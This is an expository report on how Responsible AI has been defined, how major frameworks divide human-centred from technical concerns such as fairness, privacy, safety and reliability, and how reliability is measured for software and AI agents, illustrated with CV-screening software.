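# Definitions of Responsible AI and the division between its human-centred and technical concerns

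## Where the term Responsible AI came from and how it has been defined

Responsible AI is an umbrella term for the principles and practices people use to try to make the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) acceptable. Companies, governments, standards bodies and academic researchers all use the term, usually with a list of principles that includes fairness, privacy, accountability, transparency, safety, reliability, and sometimes sustainability or human dignity. They agree on much of the list but little else, and differ in particular over whether "responsible" describes the people who build and run a system, the way those people work, or the system itself.

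A firm that receives thousands of job applications might buy software to read the CVs, score each one and pass the best few hundred to a recruiter. The vendor has trained the software on records of whom the firm hired in the past. A rejected applicant may ask whether her age or sex lowered her score, what the firm does with her data, and who will hear an appeal. The engineer who keeps the software running asks whether the same CV gets the same score on different days, and whether accuracy holds up when applicants switch to a new CV template or hide white text in the file to raise their score. She can answer these questions by running tests, but no test can determine who should hear the applicant's appeal. The firm's lawyer asks who is liable if the software goes wrong, and a trade union may ask whether software should be sorting applicants at all. People put all of these questions under the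 heading of Responsible AI.

AI in recruiting caused one of the incidents that drew public attention to AI in the late 2010s, according to *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) takes the Act as its legal starting point.

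### A label from 2017

In their history for BRAID, a publicly funded British research programme at the University of Edinburgh, Tollon and Vallor date the label to 2017. AI companies and large consulting firms adopted it then as a "reassuring-sounding banner" for research on making products meet social expectations of fairness, transparency, accountability, safety and privacy. Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM, PwC and Accenture have since written internal documents on Responsible AI. In *Responsible AI*, a statistical study of the research literature, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) also date the earliest academic work to 2017, but they give this as a reason for starting their search in 2015, not as a finding. Relatively few articles used the phrase. They collected 17,799 articles on fairness, privacy, explainability and similar topics, and the core group that explicitly referred to "responsible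 AI" numbered 380.

Companies writing AI guidelines between 2015 and 2020 could have called the subject "AI ethics". The number of academic articles with both AI and ethics in the title rose from ten in 2015 to 342 by 2020. Tollon and Vallor suggest a possible reason why many companies preferred "responsible", which they infer from the connotations of the two words. Ethics invites open questions about right, wrong and justice, which a firm may not want to raise, while "responsible" sounds like praise and is vague about what it requires. The word also suited technical departments because it could suggest that a team had done enough once it had followed the right process with the right tools, such as checklists, impact assessments and fairness benchmarks. This explanation is consistent with a 2021 finding they cite, that only half of 24 large technology firms with AI guidelines had taken any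 concrete step to apply them. Critics call such use of the label "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing.

The term also appeared in academic work in 2017, the same year as its commercial use. In June, Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist then at Delft University of Technology, wrote about ethical behaviour by machines in *Responsible Autonomy* (2017), placing her proposals within a topic she already called Responsible Artificial Intelligence. That September, a journal of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, published her *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Dignum wanted to build human values into the design of systems, whereas the commercial aim was to reassure customers, and the term has been used for both purposes since.

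### Older ideas under the new name

Many of the issues now discussed as Responsible AI are decades old. Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of cybernetics, wrote in the 1950s about how information technology would affect human values such as freedom, security and health. In the 1960s the computer scientist Donn Parker complained that people "left their ethics at the door" of the computer centre. He pressed the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American professional body in the field, to adopt guidelines on professional conduct, which it did in 1966. Over the next twenty years, philosophers made computer ethics an academic subject.

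Early computer ethicists argued about how wide their subject should be. Donald Gotterbarn, who worked on codes of conduct for software professionals, argued in 1991 that computer ethics made sense only if it was limited to actions that individual professionals control. Engineers who want a narrow definition of Responsible AI today make a similar argument about systems instead of professionals.

The closest precursor to Responsible AI is responsible research and innovation, a European approach to governing new technology that took shape between about 2011 and 2014. Its supporters describe it as "collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present" for the sake of the future. It applies to synthetic biology as well as software. *Unravelling Responsible AI* (Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, 2025) lists its four working principles: researchers should anticipate the effects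 of their work, reflect on their own assumptions, include the people whom the work will affect, and change course in response to what they learn. The paper describes Responsible AI as this general approach applied to one technology. Dignum's later textbook has a section on responsible research and innovation.

René von Schomberg, one of the founders of the approach, argued that responsibility for modern innovations has more to do with the properties of the product than with its owners and creators. On this view, the firm could call its hiring software responsible after inspecting it and finding the right properties. Tollon and Vallor object that this leaves out the setting. A system can be fair, transparent and accountable while doing something nobody should do, a possibility Keyes, Hutson and Durbin satirised in their 2019 paper *A Mulching Proposal*. The objection has force because none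 of the three properties bears on whether the system's purpose is decent. The properties still matter, though, because a firm with a decent purpose has to know whether its software works.

### Neighbouring terms

Several other terms for overlapping concerns were in use by 2017 or soon after, and writers often treat them as interchangeable. The table gives the meaning each term has in the rest of this report, with the hiring software as the example.

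| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | The research field that studies present harms, injustice and accountability in AI systems | Finding out whether the software passes over older applicants |
| Trustworthy AI | AI that merits trust, usually because evidence shows that it meets stated requirements | Test results that a buyer can inspect before signing |
| Human-centred AI | A design approach that starts from people's needs and keeps people in control | Recruiters who help to design the tool and can overrule a score |
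| AI safety | The research field that studies how increasingly capable AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it | Testing whether an AI agent in charge of all hiring would act outside its instructions |
| Alignment | Making an AI system pursue the goals or values its designers or users intend | Getting the software to look for people who would do the job well, when its data record only whom managers picked |
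| Security | Protection of a system against people who deliberately attack or misuse it | Stopping outsiders from stealing CVs or raising scores with hidden text |

"Safety" can mean a research field or a property of a system. A safe system is one without unacceptable risk of harm in its setting. Researchers on AI ethics and on AI safety have often disagreed about which harms should come first. "Trustworthy" differs from "trusted", since people can trust a bad system and distrust a good one. Alignment is an old concern. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2019), a textbook, quotes Wiener's 1960 warning that before people give a machine a purpose, they should check that it is one "which we really desire". Dignum then asks who "we" are, and answers that the word includes everyone whom AI systems affect.

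### People, process or system

Tollon and Vallor list four things that "Responsible AI" can refer to: a research agenda, an ambition for governing the technology, a desired type of product, and a community of people. Only the product is a kind of machine. Scholars who have tried to define the term are similarly divided, with some applying "responsible" to people or their practices and others to the system. The choice matters because a careful team might still produce a model that performs badly, while a careless team might get lucky and produce one that meets a definition based on the system.

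Dignum's emphasis shifted over time between the human-centred and technical concerns of Responsible AI. Her September 2017 article rests Responsible AI on three pillars: society must take responsibility for the effects of AI, through training, codes of conduct and law; AI systems need mechanisms to reason about human values and act on them; and people across cultures must take part in deciding how the technology develops. The second pillar places a requirement on machines, and Dignum wrote that "no system can be truly intelligent if it cannot understand responsibility". The same article proposed three design principles, accountability, responsibility and transparency (ART). Accountability meant explaining and justifying decisions to the people they concern. Transparency meant being able to describe, inspect and reproduce how a system reaches its decisions, and to account for its data. Responsibility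 covered the role of people and also the system's ability to answer for a decision and detect its own errors.

Two years later, in the textbook, Dignum no longer gave the machine a share of the responsibility. She writes that "responsibility can never lie with the AI system", because the system is a tool that people built for a purpose. She compares an algorithm to the recipe for an apple pie, which depends just as much on the apples and the cook, both of which somebody chose. She defines responsible AI as the development of intelligent systems according to fundamental human principles and values. The word "responsible" describes the people who develop the systems, together with everyone else in what she calls a chain of responsibility. For the hiring software, the chain would run from whoever wrote the algorithm and whoever supplied the old hiring records to the manager who bought the product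 and the recruiter who accepted its ranking.

A chain of that length is hard to use. *AI Ethics in Industry* (2019), a framework for studying software firms, rejects the chain as a definition because it is not actionable. It replaces the chain with an attitude, a developer's sense of moral obligation, and directs researchers to what developers believe responsibility is and who they think bears it. This is easier to study because researchers can interview the developers. But the rejected applicant gains little from learning that the developer felt responsible. She needs what Dignum sought, a link from the decision back to somebody who must answer for it.

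Dignum's earlier and later definitions both have followers. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) still sets out the three ART principles, but responsibility now means that developers and organisations take responsibility for their systems. Zhang and colleagues keep the 2017 demand on both systems and people. They define Responsible AI as a "socio-technical ecosystem" of techniques, developers and practitioners, in which systems reason and act according to human values and people are aware of their own accountability. Thirteen principles follow, from accountability to accessibility. This definition is so broad that it excludes very little, and an engineer could not tell from it whether a given duty falls on the software or on the team.

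Vassilakopoulou, Parmiggiani and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible AI*, define the term as the practice of developing, using and governing AI in a human-centred way, so that it deserves trust and keeps to fundamental human values. They add that Responsible AI is "not a specific category of AI artifacts", and that people remain responsible for the consequences. The practice has three parts: deciding which applications are desirable, deciding which characteristics a system should have in its particular setting, and building responsibility into how designers, managers and regulators organise their work.

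They object that many earlier definitions are circular, because writers define Responsible AI as whatever satisfies a list of Responsible AI principles and then disagree about the list. The alternative, which defines it as a practice, covers the trade union's question of whether software should sort applicants at all, which no list of product features can address. But a buyer cannot inspect a practice as she can a product, and the definition gives no threshold for when the practice is good enough.

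Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues focus on the AI system itself. They use a definition from earlier work, in which a responsible AI system ensures auditability and accountability throughout its design, development and use, according to its specifications and the regulations of its field. Auditability means that an assessor can check the system against standards, and accountability means establishing who is liable for decisions based on its output. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also set technical requirements that the other definitions lack. Developers should specify the conditions under which the system is fit to operate, which engineers of self-driving cars call the operational design domain. When inputs fall outside what the training data covered, the system should warn the user or decline to answer. Hiring software built to this standard would flag a CV from a profession absent from its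 training data instead of scoring it.

An auditor could apply this definition more readily than the others here. It still concerns people, because it includes accountability. The paper explains responsibility as what a person in charge of a task bears when accepting the consequences, and software cannot be liable for anything. The definition therefore describes a system built so that somebody can hold its owners to account.

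Researchers also disagree about which term is broader. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues treat trustworthy AI as the wider paradigm, which includes technical requirements such as robustness and explainability, and responsible AI as its legal and ethical application in a particular field. Another review treats responsible AI as the wider term.

### The review of 254 papers

Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to know whether researchers had a general definition of the term. In December 2021 they searched four scientific databases for papers published in 2020 and 2021, found 10,313, and kept 254 after screening. (The exclusions they list total 6,593, which would leave more than 3,700 papers, so the text does not fully explain the final number.) Only five of the 254 set out what defines "responsible" AI.

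Each of the five defined Responsible AI with a list. Fairness, accountability and transparency are on all five lists, privacy is on four, and safety is on two. None of the lists includes reliability by name, although one has "soundness" and another has "performance". The sample is small, but it leans heavily towards human-centred concerns over technical ones.

The reviewers then condensed the lists. They grouped fairness, accountability, inclusiveness, sustainability, dignity and several other terms under ethics. They treated transparency as a synonym for explainability, and placed soundness, which they read as reliability or stability, under security and safety. Because other papers used "ethical AI", "trustworthy AI" and "human-centred AI" in much the same sense as Responsible AI, the reviewers also collected definitions of those and looked for terms common to all four. They found that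 24% of the terms were shared: explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, ethics, security, privacy and transparency. They reclassified trust as a result that a responsible system should produce, which makes trustworthiness one part of responsibility.

Their final definition requires Responsible AI to be human-centred, trustworthy, ethical, explainable, privacy-preserving and secure. The subject of the definition is the AI, whose decisions must be fair, unbiased and explainable to users, so "responsible" here describes a system, or at least its behaviour.

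The requirement that a system give dependable results was lost as the definition developed. Soundness became part of "security and safety", which was then shortened to "security", and Göllner and colleagues define secure AI as the protection of data, above all personal data, from malicious threats. Hiring software that scored the same CV differently on different days would break no explicit term of the definition, unless one counts the loss of the user's trust.

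The search may have contributed to this result. To qualify, a paper had to contain a word for AI, the word "privacy", and a word beginning with "ethic", "explain" or "trust", so privacy was bound to feature prominently. It did not have to contain "responsible". The screening rules also removed papers on AI in robotics, autonomous driving, embedded systems and cybersecurity, some of the fields in which engineers have most to say about reliability and safety. The two-year window excluded Dignum's publications of 2017 and 2019 and everything after 2021, including the response to ChatGPT and the definition by Vassilakopoulou and her co-authors. "Five in 254" is therefore a poor estimate of how often writers on Responsible AI define their subject, because it measures how often writers on privacy and ethics, trust or explainability defined a neighbouring term in those two years.

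The broader finding also held in a different kind of search. Reyes-Cruz and her co-authors required the words "responsible" or "responsibility", covered 2013 to May 2024, and included only reviews of the literature. They screened 555 papers and kept twelve. Five of the twelve did not define or explain Responsible AI, though all assumed that readers knew what it was. The sample is small, but definitions were missing even though the search required the word itself.

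Where the twelve did use the word, it had five meanings: accountability for a decision, an organisation's commitment to society, a set of principles and practices for developers, sensible use by the public, and the motives that lead people to follow the principles. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues end by suggesting that people replace "responsible AI" with "AI made responsibly". The new wording would stop readers from supposing that the software bears the responsibility, and it would match Dignum's later view. But it would fit awkwardly with any attempt to certify a finished product.

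### Two senses of "human-centred"

The term "human-centred" also causes trouble because nearly everybody uses it, and many authors apply it to the whole of Responsible AI. Dignum describes AI itself as "human-centric and society-grounded", and Vassilakopoulou and colleagues define the entire practice by its human-centred way of working. In this sense, a stress test of the hiring software is human-centred because its purpose is to serve people.

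Others use "human-centred" for one part of the field. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) reviews 164 conference papers and defines human-centred AI separately, as an approach that brings people's requirements and needs into design, development and deployment. It defines ethical and responsible AI together, as paradigms that build in ethical values and weigh the risks to individuals and societies, and it treats all three as interdependent. Some authors use both senses in a single paper. Vassilakopoulou and her co-authors describe the whole practice as human-centred, but also list human-centred AI as one of three research traditions within it. They trace human-centred AI to the study of human-computer interaction, trustworthy AI to computer science, and ethical AI to philosophy. Göllner and her co-authors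 use "human-centered" in their review both for how developers should build every responsible system and for one item in a list of six.

From here on, this report uses "human-centred" in the narrower sense, which differs slightly from its meaning in the design tradition. Human-centred concerns are requirements about how an organisation and its systems treat people and about who answers for the outcome: fairness, privacy, accountability, inclusiveness and human oversight. Technical concerns are requirements about how a system behaves: reliability, safety, robustness and, with reservations, transparency. The wider sense would cover everything on both lists, so it could not separate them. The division depends on what a requirement is about, not on who is harmed when a system fails to meet it, since an applicant can lose a job to an erratic score as well as to a biased one.

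## How published frameworks sort the concerns

Most published frameworks for Responsible AI are lists of principles, and none of the four best known uses "human-centred" and "technical" as headings. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* sets out six principles, each with a question for designers. Amazon's technical report on its Nova family of AI models (2025) lists eight "dimensions". *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out seven requirements drawn up by experts whom the European Commission appointed. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines seven characteristics. The two companies call their subject responsible AI, and the two public bodies call theirs trustworthy AI.

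### The four lists side by side

Brackets in the table mark a concern that has no heading of its own and falls under another.

| Concern | Microsoft | Amazon | EU expert group | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Fairness | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Privacy | Privacy and security | Privacy and security | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
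| Security | Privacy and security | Privacy and security | (under Technical robustness and safety) | Secure and resilient |
| Safety | Reliability and safety | Safety | Technical robustness and safety | Safe |
| Reliability and robustness | Reliability and safety | Veracity and robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable |
| Transparency | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency | Accountable and transparent |
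| Explanation of outputs | (under Transparency) | Explainability | (under Transparency) | Explainable and interpretable |
| Accountability | Accountability | Governance, in part | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Human control | (under Accountability) | Controllability | Human agency and oversight | (under Safe) |
| Inclusiveness | Inclusiveness | None | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | (under Fair) |
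| Society and the environment | None | None | Societal and environmental well-being | (environment only, under Safe) |

Fairness, privacy, safety and transparency appear in the headings of all four lists. All four also cover security and dependable performance, though less visibly. The EU group asks for secure systems under technical robustness, and Amazon has no heading with the word "reliability", though an earlier version of the list from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, defined robustness as mechanisms to ensure that a system "operates reliably". All four lists cover reliability in some form, but none of the five academic definitions that Göllner and her co-authors found named it.

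Three of the lists include accountability. The closest item on Amazon's list is governance, which means bringing good practice into the chain of firms that supply and deploy AI. A firm could do that without having anyone to hear a rejected applicant's appeal.

Two lists give human control its own heading, but they define it differently. Amazon defines it as mechanisms to monitor and steer a system, which engineers can build. The EU group says people should be able to make informed decisions and somebody should oversee the system, which is partly a matter of staffing. Only the EU group gives society and the environment a heading, and it extends the requirement to future generations and other living beings.

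Microsoft puts reliability and safety under one heading, and the EU group does the same with robustness and safety. This suits products that harm people mainly by breaking down, but a chatbot that gives the same dangerous medical advice every time is reliable and unsafe. Amazon and NIST list safety separately.

Microsoft and Amazon both group privacy with security. In *What is responsible AI?*, Microsoft explains the pair as requirements to ensure that nobody leaks or discloses data. That explanation would not cover a recruiting firm that kept its applicants' CVs secure but used them for a purpose the applicants never agreed to. The EU group avoids this problem by putting privacy with data governance and security elsewhere, while NIST gives privacy and security separate headings.

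AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), a guide for teams that build AI products, has ten dimensions, compared with eight in Amazon's earlier Nova report. It separates privacy from security and veracity from robustness, which the Nova report paired. Privacy means obtaining, using and managing data appropriately, and security means protecting data and models from theft and hostile inputs. Veracity means factually correct output, and robustness means correct output for both expected and unexpected inputs. Teams that have to write a test for each item have good reason to separate them.

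The lists are otherwise fairly stable. Microsoft adopted its principles in 2018 and still uses the same six names. Amazon's current web page on responsible AI lists the eight dimensions in the same words as the Nova report, with a note that the company updates them as the technology changes. The EU group tried out its requirements with companies and other organisations during 2019 and published a self-assessment checklist based on those requirements in July 2020.

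NIST's list is the most likely to change. The agency released its voluntary framework in January 2023 and is now revising it, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) page. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). The seven characteristics are still in force, but the text on fairness mentions equity, so that wording may change.

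### Counts across many guidelines

Researchers have also counted principles in much larger samples than these four lists. The best-known count, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), covers 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI, including Microsoft's principles and the EU group's guidelines. Private companies wrote 19 of the documents and government agencies wrote 18, and 88% came out after 2016. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced more than a third of them, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

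The researchers coded the documents and grouped the codes into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six each appeared in fewer than half, from beneficence in 41 to solidarity in six.

Jobin and colleagues also found that documents with the same heading differed in what they required under it, although these figures are often cited as evidence of a global consensus. Under transparency, some recommended that firms disclose source code, and others recommended disclosing how they use data, the limits of the system, or their investments in AI. Audits were supported mainly by data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

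The grouping also makes the technical concerns hard to see. The researchers coded safety and security under non-maleficence, so neither is counted separately. Their listed codes don't include reliability or robustness. The nearest is "consistency", which they placed under justice and fairness. Yet the EU group's guidelines, one of the documents counted, have a whole requirement on technical robustness and safety.

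Later counts produced broadly similar results. Ienca and Vayena repeated the exercise for the Council of Europe (2020) with 116 documents and again found no principle common to all of them. The same five principles appeared most often, and the documents still differed sharply on what to do in practice. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 guidelines.

The ranking of principles depends on which documents a researcher picks and how she codes them. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) summarises several such reviews. One from 2020 compared 22 guidelines and found accountability, fairness and privacy in about 80% of them. A review of 84 documents a year earlier had found privacy in only 56%. Opinion on privacy is unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the difference probably comes from the samples and the coding. The counts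 are better evidence of which terms the documents used than of how much anybody cared about each concern.

### Frameworks that are more than lists

The EU group and NIST both organised their items into a structure. According to the EU group, trustworthy AI has three components: it should be lawful, ethical and robust. The hiring software might comply with every law and still treat applicants in a way most people would think wrong. It might also be lawful and well meant, but fail once applicants switched to a new CV template. The guidelines concentrate on the ethical and robust components, as the lawyer Julianne Hughes-Jennett noted in *New Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

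The guidelines run from the abstract to the concrete. The first chapter sets out ethical principles, the second turns them into the seven requirements, and the third is the most concrete, as the online summary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* explains. There are four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. (The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination* (2019) quotes the passage.)

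In this scheme, "ethical" and "robust" each cover both human-centred and technical concerns. The group wants systems to be robust in their social environment as well as technically. It also justifies the requirement for technical robustness and safety by the need to prevent unintentional harm, and preventing harm is one of its four ethical principles. Stress-testing the hiring software is therefore an ethical requirement under the scheme, as well as a technical one.

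NIST's structure is closer to an engineer's view. In its diagram, "valid and reliable" is the base on which the other characteristics rest, and NIST calls it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. If the hiring software's scores have nothing to do with how well people would do the job, strong encryption and clear documentation do not make it worth using. NIST describes a system as undesirable if it is secure, private and transparent but inaccurate.

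However, the base of the diagram, validity and reliability, differs less from the other characteristics than its position suggests. NIST also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which would make every characteristic necessary, and that they rarely all apply in any one setting. The most natural reading is that validity and reliability are always necessary, while other characteristics may not apply in some settings.

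The base also involves value judgements, because validity depends on the intended use. Software that accurately predicts whom managers would have picked is valid for that purpose but may be invalid for finding good workers. Somebody has to choose between the two purposes before an engineer can validate the software.

NIST draws "accountable and transparent" as a tall box beside the other characteristics because these two affect all the rest. Transparency does not guarantee that a system is secure or fair, but without it both are hard to assess.

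### Three tests for drawing the line

Microsoft, Amazon and NIST each assign a different set of concerns to the system. Five of Microsoft's principles begin "AI systems should", and only accountability begins with "People". By that wording, fairness and inclusiveness are requirements on the system. Amazon assigns five of the dimensions in its Nova report to the system, treating them as matters of how the models behave: fairness, controllability, safety, privacy and security, and veracity and robustness. It addressed these by selecting the training data and training the models on example answers and human preferences. It handled the other three, explainability, governance and transparency, by other means, such as adding invisible watermarks to the images and videos its models generate for transparency.

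Amazon's web page for cloud customers calls all eight of its dimensions, including governance, "technical properties". NIST instead regards all seven of its characteristics as socio-technical, meaning that they belong to a system together with the people, organisations and rules around it. The EU group did not divide its requirements into technical and human-centred ones.

At least three different tests could draw the line, and much of the disagreement comes from people using different ones without saying so.

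- **Subject test:** a concern is technical if the requirement is about how a system behaves, and human-centred if it is about how people are treated or who answers for the outcome.
- **Values test:** a concern is technical if people can specify it without first settling a dispute over values.
- **Measurement test:** a concern is technical if a tester can measure it on the system alone, without studying the people and organisations around it.

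The narrow sense of "human-centred" defined earlier follows the subject test. The table gives the result of all three for six concerns.

| Concern | Subject test | Values test | Measurement test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Technical | Technical | Technical |
| Security | Technical | Technical | Mostly technical |
| Safety | Technical | Human-centred | Human-centred |
| Privacy | Human-centred | Human-centred | Mixed |
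| Fairness | Human-centred | Human-centred | Technical |
| Transparency | Mixed | Human-centred | Mixed |

The values test needs a more exact statement. Applied strictly, it would class no concern as technical, because NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement for every characteristic. But a loose reading would make every concern technical, since an engineer can specify any definition of fairness once a manager has chosen one. A workable version counts a concern as technical if people with different values could still agree on whether a system meets the concern's definition.

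**Reliability** passes because, once the firm has fixed what the hiring software is supposed to do, people who otherwise disagree can agree on how often it fails. They may still disagree about how many failures are too many, but the engineer can report the failure rate without settling that question. She can also measure it on the software alone, by submitting the same CVs on different days and comparing the scores.

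**Security** is nearly as clear. NIST calls a system secure if it keeps its data confidential, intact and available by preventing unauthorised access and use. Somebody has to decide who is authorised, but that is seldom a moral question. Testers can attack the system directly. Amazon's own team developed more than 300 attack techniques against the Nova models, and an outside firm wrote over 9,700 hostile prompts. Such tests miss a thief who logs in with a recruiter's password, so security counts as only "mostly technical" on the measurement test.

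**Safety** depends partly on people's values, which is surprising because engineers usually claim it as their own. It passes the subject test because it concerns what a system does. But it is defined in terms of unacceptable risk, and people with different values will disagree about what is unacceptable. An engineer can report a system's failure rate without knowing what rate people will tolerate, but she needs to know that to report that the system is safe.

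How bad the dispute becomes depends on how harm is defined. NIST limits it to danger to human life, health, property or the environment. Few people would deny these are harms, so the argument is mainly about how much risk to accept. Amazon defines safety as preventing harmful output and misuse, and the outside firms it hired tested for hate speech, political misinformation and extremism, among other things. People disagree about what belongs in those categories, so they dispute what to count as harm as well as how much of it to allow.

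Safety also fails the measurement test. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) draws on a school of safety engineering in which safety emerges from how technical, human and organisational parts interact, so harm can occur even when each part works as intended. The same hiring software is riskier in an office where the recruiter accepts every ranking than in one where she reads the CVs herself. Testing the software alone would not show this difference.

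**Privacy** is human-centred on the subject test because it concerns people's control over information about themselves. It also fails the values test, because Amazon's definition requires obtaining and using data "appropriately", and a firm and its applicants may honestly disagree about what is appropriate. On the measurement test, the result is mixed. A tester can check whether the hiring software reveals details from old CVs, but can't tell from the software whether the applicants consented to its use of those details.

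**Fairness** produces the sharpest disagreement between the tests. It is about how people are treated, and its definition is in dispute. NIST notes that ideas of fairness differ among cultures and applications. Yet researchers measure fairness on the system more often than any other principle. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers and recorded which part of a system each one assessed. Of these, 367 (46%) measured fairness, and 321 of the fairness measures assessed the model or its output. One of the simplest compares how often different groups get a favourable result, such as the shares of older and younger applicants that the hiring software shortlists.

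The same data showed a different pattern for the other principles. Most privacy measures (63%) assessed the data that goes into a system. About two thirds of transparency measures assessed the model or output, and a third assessed how users interact with the output. Every measure of dignity, solidarity, or freedom and autonomy also assessed how users interact with the output. The study has little on safety and nothing direct on reliability because its search covered the eleven principles from the 2019 count, which put safety under non-maleficence and left reliability out.

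Many measures of fairness exist, but this does not prove that fairness can be measured on the system alone. Rismani and colleagues warn that many existing measures fail to capture the quality they are supposed to assess, and that few come with guidance on what threshold should prompt action. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities may be unable to use. The tester measures fairness by one definition, which someone had to choose.

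Policymakers have mostly not chosen a definition of fairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) examines what legal and policy texts require under fairness, including the EU AI Act and the 2024 revision of the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). None of these texts selects a criterion. A firm that relies on the measurement test will reasonably assign fairness to its engineers, who have the tools to measure it. If nobody else has chosen a definition, the engineers will choose one when they pick a metric, perhaps without noticing that they have settled a question about values.

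**Transparency** does not fit well anywhere. It means that information about a system is available, which is neither a way of behaving nor a way of treating people, although applicants who cannot find out why the software rejected them may feel badly treated. It fails the values test because firms and the public disagree about how much a firm should disclose, and NIST mentions the need to protect proprietary information. A tester can measure whether the hiring software produces an explanation with each score, but she can find out whether the explanation helps applicants only by asking them.

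Reliability is therefore the only one of the six concerns that is purely technical under all three tests. The subject test is still the most convenient for dividing up work, because it clearly classifies every concern except transparency. Its main weakness is that it assigns safety to engineers alone, when they also need someone to tell them how much risk is acceptable, and to whom.

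## Reliability, robustness, safety and transparency as measurable properties

Engineers had to define reliability and safety for aircraft, telephone exchanges and nuclear plants long before companies sold CV-screening software. In 1980 two professional bodies set up a joint committee to agree on a vocabulary for computers. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues published a much expanded version of that vocabulary in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004).

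"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" defines dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". Because every system fails sometimes, the paper adds a definition that an engineer can check, under which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Its taxonomy divides dependability and security into six attributes.

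| Attribute | Definition | Hiring software that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | Runs whenever the recruiter opens it |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | Keeps scoring correctly through a whole hiring round |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment | Does nobody grave harm, even when it fails |
| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations | Keeps stored scores as they were |
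| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modification and repair | Accepts an update for a new CV template |
| Confidentiality | Absence of unauthorised disclosure | Keeps CVs from outsiders |

Security combines availability, integrity and confidentiality. Robustness is a secondary attribute, defined as dependability despite faults from outside the system. The taxonomy does not include transparency, although trust in a system seems hard to justify without information about it.

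The taxonomy also distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, terms that people use loosely. A fault is a cause, such as code that reads European dates in the American order. An error is the resulting wrong state inside the system, such as a career that appears two years shorter than it was. A failure occurs when the service itself goes wrong, here when the bad score reaches the recruiter. Many errors never cause a failure. A system can also fail while meeting its specification, if the specification described the job badly. Hiring software that accurately predicts whom managers used to pick may fail in this way.

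Avizienis and colleagues defined the attributes but did not say how to measure them, because they believed engineers had not yet agreed on measures.

### Reliability

Krishnan (2003), in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, states reliability as a probability: R(t) is the chance that a system survives throughout the period from 0 to t. To calculate it, an engineer needs the failure rate, λ. In the simplest case λ is constant, so a system that is still working has the same chance, λ × dt, of failing in the next short interval dt, however long it has already run. R then shrinks by the same fraction in every interval, which gives

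R(t) = exp(−λt)

and an average time to failure of 1/λ. A server that fails on average once in 1,000 hours has a 90% chance of running for 100 hours without failing, but only a 37% chance of reaching 1,000.

A constant failure rate is often a poor assumption. Machine parts wear out, so their failure rate rises with age. Software does not wear out, but it fails when an input triggers a fault, so its failure rate depends on the inputs it receives. Engineers therefore try to test software on inputs that resemble those it will receive in use, which they call its operational profile. A failure rate measured on one firm's CVs may be wrong for another firm's.

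Similar arithmetic, with steps in place of hours, applies to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching a database, writing to a candidate and booking an interview. If each step has an independent 99% chance of success and one failed step ruins the task, the chance of completing a 50-step task is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent would have to succeed on about 99.98% of its steps, or fail about once in 5,000. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes in time do better than this.

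The same calculation applies to repeated attempts at a whole task. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a 0.9⁸ chance, about 43%, of succeeding eight times in a row. τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, which measures success on all of k attempts. An older measure, pass@k, counts success on at least one of k attempts, which suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep the one that works. An airline's agent has to get each customer's refund request right on the first attempt, so pass^k is closer to what the airline needs to know.

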